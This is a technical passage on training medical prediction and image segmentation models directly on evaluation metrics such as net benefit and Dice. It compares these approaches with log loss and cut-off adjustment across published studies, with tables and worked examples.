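The search needs no gradient. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of patient and threshold, which is 1 if the patient's score reaches the cut-off. Constraints tie these variables to the scorecard's points. For each family of scorecards, the solver calculates an upper limit on the objective by temporarily allowing fractional values, and it discards the whole family if that limit is below the value of the best scorecard found so far. If the solver finishes, the scorecard it returns is certain to be the best. However, 1,000 patients and ten thresholds already require 10,000 yes-or-no variables.

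Chi and Birbil prove that the problem is NP-hard. When there is a single threshold of 50% and the penalty C₀ is too small for using fewer predictors to outweigh one extra error, the problem is the same as finding the most accurate linear rule, which is known to be NP-hard.

For large datasets they use simulated annealing instead. This method changes the scorecard at random, keeps every improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse scorecard, but less often as the search continues. In the example with four patients, it could accept the fall from 0.250 to 0.222 that blocks a simpler search, and then reach 0.472. It cannot guarantee the best scorecard, or even a good one.

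After the search, the developer sets the predicted risk for each range of scores to the observed frequency in the training patients. This never lowers the objective if the thresholds have the right weights. If 25% of the patients between the cut-offs for 10% and 20% have the disease, treating them is worthwhile at a threshold of 20%, so moving them up a group raises net benefit. In the best scorecard, every group's observed frequency therefore already lies between its two thresholds.

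In a comparison on eight public datasets, four of them medical, the scorecards used significantly fewer predictors than logistic regression, but their net benefit was not significantly different from that of the other models. These are the results for three of the medical datasets, where the score is the average net benefit over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%:

| Dataset | Patients | Scorecard, training | Scorecard, test | Logistic regression, training | Logistic regression, test |
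|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 683 | 0.325 | 0.305 | 0.318 | 0.310 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.359 | 0.206 | 0.332 | 0.269 |
| Breast masses on mammograms | 961 | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.256 | 0.248 |

As expected, the scorecard did better on the training patients in all three datasets, but on new patients it was ahead only for mammograms. For heart disease, it fell far behind on new patients. That dataset had 32 predictors for 303 patients, so the search could find scorecards that suited the training patients by chance. An older scorecard method that minimises the number of errors had the same problem, falling from 0.359 on the training patients to 0.228 on new ones. The test results varied widely between the ten parts of the dataset, so the size of the deficit is uncertain.

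The search also had a ten-minute limit, and on several datasets it ran out of time before proving its scorecard was the best. A longer search might have found better scorecards, though for heart disease that could have made the overfitting worse.

The benchmark is not a strong test of the hypothesis, because it gives equal weight to thresholds from 0 to 90%. Net benefit divides regret by 1 − c, so the same regret counts 4.5 times as much at a threshold of 80% as at 10%. A weighted average of regret over nearly all thresholds is close to a proper loss, and logistic regression already does well on proper losses. The case for training on net benefit is stronger when doctors use only a narrow range of thresholds.

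### Replacing the jump with a slope

Gorgels and colleagues make net benefit suitable for gradient descent by allowing partial treatment. In ordinary net benefit, a patient counts as either treated or untreated. In smooth net benefit, each patient has a treated share s, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the predicted risk r rises:

s = 1/(1 + exp(−k(r − t)))

smooth net benefit = average over patients of s × v

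where v is 1 for a patient with the disease and −t/(1 − t) for a patient without it. The sharpness k determines how steep the curve is. At a threshold of 10%, the treated shares are:

| Predicted risk | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 40% | 27% | Do not treat |
| 5% | 49% | 45% | 38% | Do not treat |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Treat |
| 20% | 52% | 60% | 73% | Treat |
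| 60% | 62% | 88% | 99% | Treat |

Even at the highest sharpness tested in the experiments, a patient with a predicted risk of zero counts as 27% treated. The approximation is poor because the threshold is only 10%, and the curve does not flatten out between there and zero.

Such errors can change which model looks better. If each division in the three-group example predicts the observed frequencies, the results at a threshold of 10% are:

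| Division | Smooth, k = 4 | Smooth, k = 10 | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle / high | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| Low / middle and high | 0.077 | 0.104 | 0.128 |

With k = 4 the wrong division is ahead, and with k = 10 the right one is barely ahead. A higher k would be more accurate, but then fewer patients would have any influence. The slope of one patient's contribution with respect to their predicted risk is

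slope = v × k × s × (1 − s)

This is a bell-shaped curve when plotted against predicted risk, with its peak at t, where it equals v × k/4. It is positive for patients with the disease, so training raises their predicted risks, and negative for those without it. With k = 10 and t = 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 60% has less than 3% of the influence of one at the threshold, while a patient at 0% has 79%.

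In a logistic regression, the slope for a coefficient is the expression above multiplied by r(1 − r) and by the predictor value. The factor r(1 − r) reflects that predicted risks near 0 or 1 hardly move when a coefficient changes. With k = 10 and t = 10%, patients with a predicted risk of about 19% then have the most influence, other things being equal. At the low thresholds common in medicine, patients somewhat above the threshold therefore influence the fit most.

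The version for XGBoost avoids this by applying the curve to the log-odds instead of the risk. Influence then peaks exactly at the threshold, and a patient whose predicted risk is close to zero has a treated share close to zero. But the same k now concentrates influence in a much narrower range of risks. With k = 10, the patients with more than half of the maximum influence have predicted risks between 8.5% and 11.7%, compared with 0 to about 28% when the curve is applied to the risk.

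### Training on smooth net benefit

If training started from random coefficients, many patients might be in the flat parts of the curve and the software could stop at a poor solution. Gorgels and colleagues therefore start from a log loss model and sharpen the curve in stages:

1. Fit the model by minimising log loss.
2. Continue training on smooth net benefit with k = 1. After each round, compute the true net benefit and save the model if it has improved by more than a small margin.
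3. When several rounds have passed without an improvement, raise k to 4, and later to 10, and repeat step 2.
4. Return the saved model with the highest true net benefit.

The first step puts the predictions in a sensible range. Training with k = 1 then lets nearly every patient influence the fit. At a threshold of 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 90% has 86% of the maximum slope, compared with about 0.1% when k is 10. Once the model is near a good solution, raising k brings the objective closer to true net benefit.

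Step 4 is necessary because smooth net benefit can keep rising while true net benefit stays the same or falls. If the extra training never improves true net benefit, the developer keeps the log loss model. For XGBoost, the researchers computed true net benefit on separate validation patients. For logistic regression and for generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve for each predictor, they used the training patients, so chance patterns could influence the choice of model. They also averaged net benefit over thresholds within 2.5 percentage points of the target. The method did not consistently beat log loss in their experiments.

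### Turning other metrics into losses

The same approach works for any metric calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. The sum of the treated shares is a smooth count of true positives when taken over patients with the disease, and of false positives when taken over patients without it. AnyLoss, the method of Han and colleagues, puts these smooth counts into the formula for accuracy, F1 or another metric and minimises 1 minus the result. Soft Dice, a common loss for outlining organs and tumours on scans, is a similar smooth version of F1.

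AnyLoss uses a much steeper curve than Gorgels and colleagues do, with a sharpness of 73. Han and colleagues found that steeper curves made training faster and lowered the loss it reached, up to a point. Above a sharpness of about 73.5, a predicted risk of 100% gives a treated share so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, which makes the slope zero and stops training.

Below that limit the slope is nonzero but can be far too small to matter. At a sharpness of 73, only patients with predicted risks within about 2.4 percentage points of the threshold have more than half the maximum influence. AnyLoss also puts the threshold at 50%, so for most clinical decisions a developer would have to move the centre of the curve to t. A smooth F1 still implies the same relative weights for false positives and false negatives as ordinary F1, and those weights have nothing to do with the treatment.

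### Smoothing as a random decision

The treated share, s, can also be read as a probability. Suppose a doctor draws a new threshold at random for each patient from a bell-shaped distribution centred on t. Then s is the probability that the patient's predicted risk is above the threshold, and smooth net benefit is the doctor's average net benefit over these random thresholds. Han and colleagues describe an earlier method, score-oriented losses, that starts by treating the threshold as random.

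The 27% figure comes from the spread of the random threshold, which has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points when k = 10. If the threshold is centred on 10%, it falls below zero 27% of the time, and the doctor then treats everyone.

Randomness also makes it possible to train on rewards that have no gradient at all. Although the reward for each decision may jump, the average reward changes smoothly with the probability of each decision. Policy-gradient methods use this fact. The simplest is REINFORCE, and *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) gives its formula, which for a single decision is

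slope of average reward = average of (reward × slope of the log probability of the chosen action)

The software tries an action, observes the reward, and makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward. It needs only the value of the reward. Suppose the model treats a patient who has the disease with probability 0.4, and the reward is 1 for treating and 0 for not treating. If increasing a coefficient raises the probability of treatment at a rate of 1, it raises the log probability at a rate of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The reward times this second rate is 2.5 in the 40% of trials where the model treats and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1. That is the correct slope, because the average reward equals the probability of treatment.

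A yes-or-no treatment decision doesn't need policy gradients. It has only two possible actions, so we can calculate the average over them exactly, and sampling actions at random would only add noise. Policy gradients are useful when the model has a huge number of possible outputs, as when it writes a report or generates a sequence of medical events.

### Rewards in hospital records and radiology

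*Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied policy gradients to a model already trained to predict the next event in a patient's hospital record, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate the risk of readmission within 30 days, the model generates 20 possible futures for the patient. Futures that end before the answer is clear are excluded, and the predicted risk is the share of the rest that include a readmission.

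During the extra training, the model generated eight futures for each patient. Each future received a reward of 1 if it was right about readmission and 0 otherwise. The software compared each reward with the average across that patient's eight futures. If six of the eight were right, the software made the events in those six slightly more likely and the events in the other two less likely.

The better of two versions of this training raised the AUROC from 0.7385 to 0.7515. At a sensitivity of 90%, the share of patients wrongly flagged fell by 6.7 percentage points. The average gap between predicted and observed risks fell from 0.082 to 0.039.

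Most of the gain in AUROC may have come from training the model on readmission, rather than from using rewards to do so. When the researchers trained the same model as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, its AUROC was 0.7486, higher than the 0.7455 of the other reward-trained version. The reward also did not measure clinical utility, because it weighted false positives and false negatives equally, on training data with equal numbers of readmitted and non-readmitted patients. The study shows that policy gradients can work on clinical records, but testing the hypothesis would require rewards based on the benefit and harm of a particular decision.

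*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of reward matters. The researchers trained a model that writes chest X-ray reports, using as the reward RadCliQ, a score that combines three measures of similarity to a radiologist's report. RadCliQ improved from 1.14 to 0.86 (lower is better), and a separate measure of clinical correctness, which they had not used as a reward, improved from 29.1 to 32.7. But when they rewarded only the RadCliQ component that measures agreement on clinical findings and their relations, only that component improved, and the model wrote very short reports.

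They also trained the model to draw boxes around abnormalities. The usual metric counts a box as correct if its overlap with the radiologist's box is above 50%. Policy gradients could have used that metric directly, despite its jump at 50%, but the researchers gave partial credit for partial overlap because a smoother reward is more stable and informative.

### Why the outputs stop being risks

Training on smooth net benefit at a single threshold has a price. For patients with true risk p, the average value of v is (p − t)/(1 − t), so their expected contribution is

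s × (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since s always rises with predicted risk, the best prediction is 100% for patients whose true risk is above t and 0% for those whose true risk is below it. An unrestricted model would therefore make the right decision for every patient at t, but its outputs would no longer be risks.

The random threshold gives an intuitive reason. Suppose a patient's risk is 15% and the target threshold is 10%. Sometimes the random threshold is 20%, so the doctor does not treat. But the harm of a false positive is still 1/9, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%, so not treating counts as a mistake. The model can avoid this mistake by predicting a higher risk. In the bounded Brier score, the harm changes with the threshold, so exaggerating the risk does not improve the score.

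Even a logistic regression can exaggerate, by stretching its coefficients and adjusting the constant so that the same patients remain above the threshold. The table shows what happens in the three-group example when the model triples each group's distance from the threshold in log-odds, and when it can predict anything:

| | True risks | Stretched by three | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 4% | 0.6% | 0% |
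| Middle group | 15% | 31% | 100% |
| High group | 60% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Smooth net benefit at 10%, k = 10 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.119 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

Smooth net benefit improves although no decision at 10% has changed. At 20%, both altered models are worse than the true risks, because doctors would now treat the middle group. Recalibration can fully repair the stretched model by dividing the distances by three. The unrestricted model gives the middle and high groups the same output, so recalibration can't separate them and can at best give both a risk of 33%.

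In practice, penalties on large coefficients limit stretching, and so does a short training run that starts from the log loss model. Choosing the saved model by true net benefit also helps, since stretching alone does not raise it. The hospital model that generates futures might be an example of these limits. It was rewarded for right answers, which also favours predictions of 0 or 100%, yet calibration improved, perhaps because training lasted for only one pass through the data.

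Using several thresholds, each with its own harm, distorts the predicted risks less, as in the scorecards of Chi and Birbil. With thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the best output for a patient whose risk is 12% lies between 10% and 15%, but only if the smoothing is narrower than the gaps between thresholds. With k = 10 on the risk scale, the four curves overlap so much that the best output for this patient is about 6.5%, and doctors using a 10% threshold would wrongly leave the patient untreated.

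A clinic that trains a model for a single threshold may therefore need a second model, fitted by log loss, to estimate patients' risk. The two models could disagree, so a patient might hear that her risk is 8%, below the 10% threshold, and still get a recommendation for treatment.

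## Tests of training directly on the evaluation metric

A clinic might accept two conflicting models if training on net benefit led to better decisions for new patients. Gorgels and colleagues tested whether it does on 45 datasets. They fitted models by log loss, trained them further on smooth net benefit, and compared the two versions on held-out patients.

### A straight line through a bent relationship

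The extra training should help in their artificial example, where a straight line has to fit a bent relationship. The only predictor, x, is spread evenly between −2 and 2. As x goes from −2 to 0, the log-odds of disease rise slowly from −1.67 to −1 (a true risk of 16% rising to 27%). As x goes from 0 to 2, they rise steeply to 3 (a risk of 95%). The line with the lowest log loss is too steep on the left and too shallow on the right.

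The net benefits given earlier, 0.036 for this line and 0.063 for the best possible one, correspond to a decision threshold of 85%, where treating no one gives zero. At other thresholds, the same example gives quite different losses:

| Threshold | Best rule: treat if x is above | Fitted line: treat if x is above | Net benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.16 | −0.94 | 0.0004 |
| 30% | 0.08 | −0.47 | 0.008 |
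| 50% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| 85% | 1.37 | 1.76 | 0.027 |

At 20%, a more typical threshold in medicine, the fitted line costs almost nothing, even though it has the wrong shape.

The developer could also repair this model without retraining it by changing the cut-off, because with one predictor every rising line ranks the patients in the same order. Treating patients whose predicted risk is above 78% would give the full 0.063. With several predictors, a badly fitting model can also rank patients in the wrong order, which no cut-off can repair. Training on net benefit can help more in that case.

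### Heart disease in Framingham

The first real dataset came from the Framingham Heart Study. It had 3,781 people, of whom 630 (16.7%) developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. Gorgels and colleagues trained on 80% of the people and tested on the other 20%, rotating the groups five times. The table shows the average net benefit on the test groups around each target threshold:

| Model and training | 5% | 10% | 20% |
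|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, log loss | 0.1271 | 0.0967 | 0.0515 |
| Logistic regression, smooth net benefit | 0.1266 | 0.0948 | 0.0481 |
| Additive model, log loss | 0.1271 | 0.0968 | 0.0514 |
| Additive model, smooth net benefit | 0.1266 | 0.0943 | 0.0493 |
| XGBoost, log loss | 0.1263 | 0.0952 | 0.0471 |
| XGBoost, smooth net benefit (best of three versions) | 0.1262 | 0.0940 | 0.0470 |

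Log loss did better in all 15 comparisons, counting the three versions of XGBoost separately. The differences were small, and every confidence interval included zero. The largest difference, for logistic regression at 20%, amounts to about three true positives per 1,000 people.

There was probably little to gain here, because logistic regression seems to have already captured most of the useful information in the predictors. XGBoost can fit curved relationships and interactions that logistic regression misses, yet its net benefit was slightly lower at all three thresholds.

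### Forty-four benchmark datasets

The larger test used 44 datasets of 1,000 to 539,383 cases each from TabZilla, a public collection for comparing machine learning methods on tables of data. For each dataset, the researchers set the threshold at the prevalence of the outcome. If the prevalence was below 40% or above 60%, they also ran the test with the threshold at 1 minus the prevalence. This gave 72 combinations of dataset and threshold.

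They left out 13 combinations in which both versions of logistic regression were either useless or almost perfect, since neither could show a difference. For the remaining 59, they divided net benefit by prevalence, so that a perfect model scores 1:

| Model | Log loss | Smooth net benefit | Log loss, then local temperature scaling | Log loss, then local Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 | 0.5718 | 0.5689 |
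| Additive model | 0.5921 | 0.5625 | 0.5885 | 0.5862 |
| XGBoost | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 | 0.6535 | 0.6300 |

Only logistic regression improved, by 0.0096 (95% confidence interval −0.0001 to 0.0193). If 20% of patients have the outcome, that is about two more true positives per 1,000 patients. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost, with both fitted by log loss, raised the score by 0.108, about 11 times as much.

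The gain for logistic regression is probably not just chance. The interval was entirely in favour of smooth net benefit in 19 of the 59 combinations and entirely in favour of log loss in 3. These counts overstate the certainty somewhat, because the five training sets used for each interval overlap and some datasets appear at two thresholds.

For additive models, the average fell by 0.0296, but the interval was wide, from −0.0721 to 0.0129. Overfitting may explain some of the fall, because the researchers used the training patients to choose which saved version of these models to use.

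### Where logistic regression gained

If training on smooth net benefit helps when a model is too rigid, logistic regression should gain most from it on the datasets where XGBoost beats it by the widest margin. Gorgels and colleagues checked this in 43 datasets with the threshold set at the prevalence. The gain and XGBoost's margin are both measured against the same logistic regression, so if that model did poorly on the test data by chance, both would be inflated and would appear linked. To avoid this, they measured one difference on three of the five test groups and the other on the remaining two, then swapped the groups.

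The correlation was 0.49 both times, after adjustment for the number of cases and predictors. This supports the explanation from the artificial example but weakens the practical case for smooth net benefit. The datasets where smooth net benefit helped most were generally those where a more flexible model would also have helped, and on average the flexible model helped far more. The finding matters mainly to developers who need a simple formula, for instance because doctors must be able to check it by hand.

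The gain could also have come from correcting the level of risk near the threshold, without changing the ranking. To test this, the researchers recalibrated the log loss models using only the training patients whose predicted risks were within 10 percentage points of the threshold, widening the band until it held at least 50 patients with the outcome and 50 without. They used temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one factor, and Platt scaling, which also adds a constant.

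For logistic regression, local temperature scaling raised the score by 0.0049, about half the 0.0096 gained with smooth net benefit, and Platt scaling raised it by 0.0021. Gorgels and colleagues conclude that recalibration alone does not seem to explain the gain from smooth net benefit. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for temperature scaling, −0.0021 to 0.0119, includes 0.0096. Local recalibration made XGBoost clearly worse, probably because the researchers recalibrated it on the same patients they had trained it on. A flexible model's predictions for those patients are unrealistically good, so they are a poor guide to how its predictions for new patients should be corrected.

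The gain from training on smooth net benefit disappeared with less data. The researchers cut the training sets to the smallest size that still had at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. Over 50 combinations, logistic regression scored 0.5542 with log loss and 0.5505 with smooth net benefit, a difference of −0.0037 (95% interval −0.0125 to 0.0050). XGBoost still scored 0.6006. Many clinical datasets are no larger than this; the GUSTO-I heart attack model, for example, was based on 135 deaths.

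### What the experiments leave open

Coarse smoothing of net benefit and penalties chosen for log loss may have held back the logistic regression and additive models. However, XGBoost used a much closer approximation and settings chosen specifically for net benefit, and it did not improve either.

The choice of thresholds is a bigger limitation. Net benefit divided by prevalence equals

sensitivity − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)/prevalence × t/(1 − t)

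When t equals the prevalence, the last two factors cancel and leave sensitivity + specificity − 1. In most of the benchmark, the researchers therefore tested models on almost the same sum that the STRATOS guidance rejects for choosing a threshold. In the other runs, an outcome that affects 10% of patients had a threshold of 90%. Clinical thresholds are often well below the prevalence, as in ovarian tumour surgery. Only the Framingham experiment used thresholds chosen for clinical reasons.

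TabZilla is also not a medical collection, and the researchers say few large medical datasets are public. The results are good evidence that smooth net benefit should not replace log loss by default, but they cannot rule out that it would give a useful gain for a particular clinical decision with a simple model and plenty of data.

### Dice and soft Dice

In medical imaging, training on a smoothed metric is already standard. The task is segmentation, which means marking the part of an image that belongs to an organ or a tumour. A neural network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the target, and the software marks the pixels above a cut-off. (In a three-dimensional scan, the pixels are called voxels.)

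The usual metric is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (marked area + true area)

If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the software marks 80, of which 70 are correct, the Dice score is 140/180 = 0.78. This is the F1 score with pixels in place of patients. It has no gradient, for the same reason as F1. Soft Dice replaces the marked pixels with the predicted probabilities, so the loss is

soft Dice loss = 1 − 2 × sum of (p × y) / (sum of p + sum of y)

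where p is a pixel's probability and y is 1 inside the target and 0 outside it.

### The early comparisons

Bertels, Eelbode and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation*, compared log loss with soft Dice and two similar losses on five tasks. The three metric-based losses gave better Dice scores on four tasks and about the same on the fifth, with little difference among themselves. Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, added a sixth task and found the same pattern. As in the net benefit experiments, they first trained every network on log loss and then continued with the loss under test:

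| Task | Images | Log loss | Weighted log loss | Soft Dice | Half the soft Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 285 | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.44 |
| Stroke, final damage | 43 | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.18 |
| Stroke, early damage | 94 | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.27 |
| Wisdom tooth | 400 | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.47 |
| Bowel polyp | 1,166 | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.656 | 0.33 |
| White matter damage | 60 | 0.672 | 0.492 | 0.712 | 0.36 |

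These gains are much larger than any from smooth net benefit. But Eelbode and colleagues used a 50% cut-off for every network, and they noticed that networks trained on log loss tended to mark too little.

A cut-off of 50% is right for accuracy but not for Dice. As with F1, marking one more pixel raises the Dice score only if that pixel's probability is more than half the current score. The last column of the table uses this rule to estimate the best cut-off for each task. These estimates are rough because the best cut-off differs from image to image. Log loss did almost as well as soft Dice for wisdom teeth, where the estimate is 47%, and was furthest behind on the two stroke tasks, where the estimates are 18% and 27%.

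The wrong cut-off also explains why weighting did so badly for white matter damage. The researchers weighted the pixels so that target and background counted equally. As with class weights for patients, this lowered the effective cut-off from 50% to the share of target pixels, about 0.5%, so the software marked far too many pixels as damage.

### Log loss with a better cut-off

*RankSEG* (2022) proposes keeping the log loss network and choosing a new cut-off for each image. The software ranks the pixels by probability, calculates the expected Dice score for marking the top one, the top two and so on, and keeps the best number. Wang and Dai (2025), in *RankSEG-RMA*, who made the method much faster, give an example with only two pixels, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. If the pixels are independent, marking both gives an expected Dice score of 0.64, and marking only the first gives 0.61.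 A cut-off of 50% would wrongly leave out the second pixel. (Wang and Dai print 0.827 instead of 0.64, but the conclusion is the same.)

Nordström, Hult and Maki (2023), in *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation*, tested whether the cut-off explains the advantage of soft Dice. They used 400 CT scans for each of three organs and distorted the expert outlines at random, as if someone with shaky hands had drawn them. They then trained networks on log loss and on soft Dice. For log loss, they tried both the 50% cut-off and one at half the best achievable Dice score:

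| Organ and distortion | Log loss, 50% | Soft Dice, 50% | Log loss, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, none | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Kidney, strongest | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.706 |
| Aorta, none | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Aorta, strongest | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.656 |
| Oesophagus, none | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Oesophagus, strongest | 0.144 | 0.311 | 0.349 |

With the adjusted cut-off, log loss matched or beat soft Dice. The published version, *The Impact Label Noise and Choice of Threshold has on Cross-Entropy* (Nordström, Maki and Hult, 2025), concludes that developers can get the performance of soft Dice while keeping the stability and informative probabilities of log loss.

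However, the distortions were artificial, and the losses differed clearly only when Dice scores were already low. In the earlier comparison, soft Dice was also 0.022 ahead for brain tumours. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to about 44%, which should be the best value for these tumours, might not close that gap.

Bouteille, Jonske and colleagues (2026), in *UnionCE*, provide a newer test on real lesions. They compared log loss using an adjusted cut-off with the sum of soft Dice and log loss using a 50% cut-off. The sum is a common choice in practice:

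| Lesions | Dice, log loss | Dice, combined loss | False detections per healthy scan, log loss | False detections per healthy scan, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, whole body | 0.578 | 0.593 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Stroke | 0.645 | 0.655 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Brain metastases | 0.766 | 0.753 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Liver tumours | 0.533 | 0.574 | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Brain microbleeds | 0.482 | 0.439 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

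Log loss with an adjusted cut-off gave a higher Dice score than training with soft Dice on two datasets and a lower one on three, so adjusting the cut-off does not always make up for leaving out soft Dice. Dice also rewards a low cut-off when the network is unsure, which produces false alarms on scans without the lesion.

The same study shows how much the cut-off can matter. Its proposed loss, UnionCE, is a form of log loss that gives small and large lesions similar weight. Switching networks trained with UnionCE from a 50% cut-off to the adjusted one raised the Dice score by 0.019 to 0.081. These gains are about as large as the gaps between losses in the 2020 comparison. For the combined loss, the same switch changed the score by between −0.010 and +0.038. The switch also changed how the software averaged its predictions and when it left a scan unmarked, so the cut-off may not account for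 the whole effect.

Choosing one cut-off per image has a theoretical limit too. *On the Relaxation of Conditional Independence Assumption for Image Segmentation* (2026) points out that when pixels depend on each other, the most probable pixels are not always the best set to mark. Suppose one pixel has a 60% chance of belonging to a ten-pixel lesion whose other pixels are almost impossible to predict, and another has a 40% chance of being a one-pixel lesion. Marking only the first gives an expected Dice score of 0.6 × 2/11 = 0.11, compared with 0.40 for marking only the second.

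### The cost to calibration

Soft Dice distorts probabilities in the same way as smooth net benefit. Its best output is 100% for every pixel whose true probability is above half the best Dice score, and 0% for every pixel below it. *Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens during training. Suppose a network cannot tell a group of pixels apart, and 30% of them belong to the tumour. The upward and downward slopes balance at a probability of 30% with log loss, but only at 0% or 100% with soft Dice.

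Soft Dice also does little to correct confident mistakes, because its slope includes the factor p(1 − p). Bouteille and colleagues consider a missed lesion that makes up a tenth of the target area. As the network's confidence in its mistake rises from 90% to 99%, the total slope for soft Dice falls by a factor of nine, while the slope for log loss rises by a tenth.

Lux and colleagues tried to fix both problems by replacing p(1 − p) with the size of the error, as in log loss. These are the results for breast masses on mammograms, averaged over the five best of 25 runs:

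| Training | Dice | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.662 | 0.019 | 0.0038 |
| Soft Dice | 0.649 | 0.057 | 0.0058 |
| Soft Dice + log loss | 0.718 | 0.033 | 0.0049 |
| Soft Dice with altered slopes | 0.743 | 0.016 | 0.0026 |

Soft Dice alone had three times the log loss of the network trained on log loss, without a better Dice score. The altered version did well on everything. In effect, it is log loss with extra weight on the target pixels. If the current Dice score is D, the slopes balance when

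p/(1 − p) = (2 − D)/D × r/(1 − r)

where r is the share of the group that belongs to the target. At a Dice score of 0.74, a group with r = 37% gets a probability of 50%. The weight therefore moves the best cut-off for Dice, which is D/2, to 50%, where the software applies it. A class weight does the same for a clinical threshold, except that this one adjusts itself as training proceeds.

Overconfidence matters most when the target is absent. Galdran, Carneiro and González Ballester (2022), in *On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses*, trained networks only on images that contained a polyp, then tested them on 200 images with a polyp and 20 without. Soft Dice alone had the worst average score with all eight network designs they tried. Although 9% of the test images had no polyp, one typical design left only 1% unmarked when trained on soft Dice, compared with 7% when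 trained on log loss. On images that all contained a polyp, adding log loss and soft Dice worked better than using either alone.

### Why the two fields may disagree

The studies differ mainly in the cut-off they applied to the log loss models' predictions after training. Gorgels and colleagues used the clinical threshold t, which is the right cut-off for net benefit if the predicted risks are correct. The early segmentation studies used 50%, which is usually wrong for Dice. In the earlier example with three risk groups and a threshold of 10%, correct risks have a net benefit of 0.128. With a cut-off of 50%, the same risks would have a net benefit of 0.111, and a model trained on net benefit would look better without using any more information about the patients.

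The right cut-off is also harder to find for Dice than for net benefit. Net benefit is an average over patients, so its cut-off, t, is known before training and is the same for every patient. Dice is a ratio, so its best cut-off depends on all the other pixels in the image. A network trained on soft Dice learns to make that adjustment itself, whereas a developer who uses log loss has to make it in a separate step.

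Imbalance is a less convincing explanation. Log loss gives a small lesion little influence because it has few pixels, and the target covered about 0.5% to 7% of the image in the 2020 tasks. But when Eelbode and colleagues trained on only part of each polyp image, so that the target made up a larger share of the pixels, soft Dice was still better at a target-to-background ratio of one to two.

Lesion size may matter more than the overall balance. The average Dice score gives every image equal weight, however small its lesion, whereas log loss gives every pixel equal weight. Bouteille and colleagues addressed this with UnionCE, which reweights log loss instead of smoothing a metric. Compared with the combined loss, UnionCE raised the F1 score for detecting whole lesions by an average of 4.8 percentage points. It raised the Dice score on four of five datasets for one type of network but lowered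 it on four of five for another.

The amount of data near the cut-off probably also matters. A three-dimensional scan in the 2020 comparison had about 1.5 million voxels, many of them along the uncertain edge of the target. Neighbouring voxels are similar, so they carry less information than the same number of patients would, but they still give soft Dice a fairly steady gradient. In Framingham, each training set had about 500 people who developed heart disease, and only some of them had predicted risks near the threshold.
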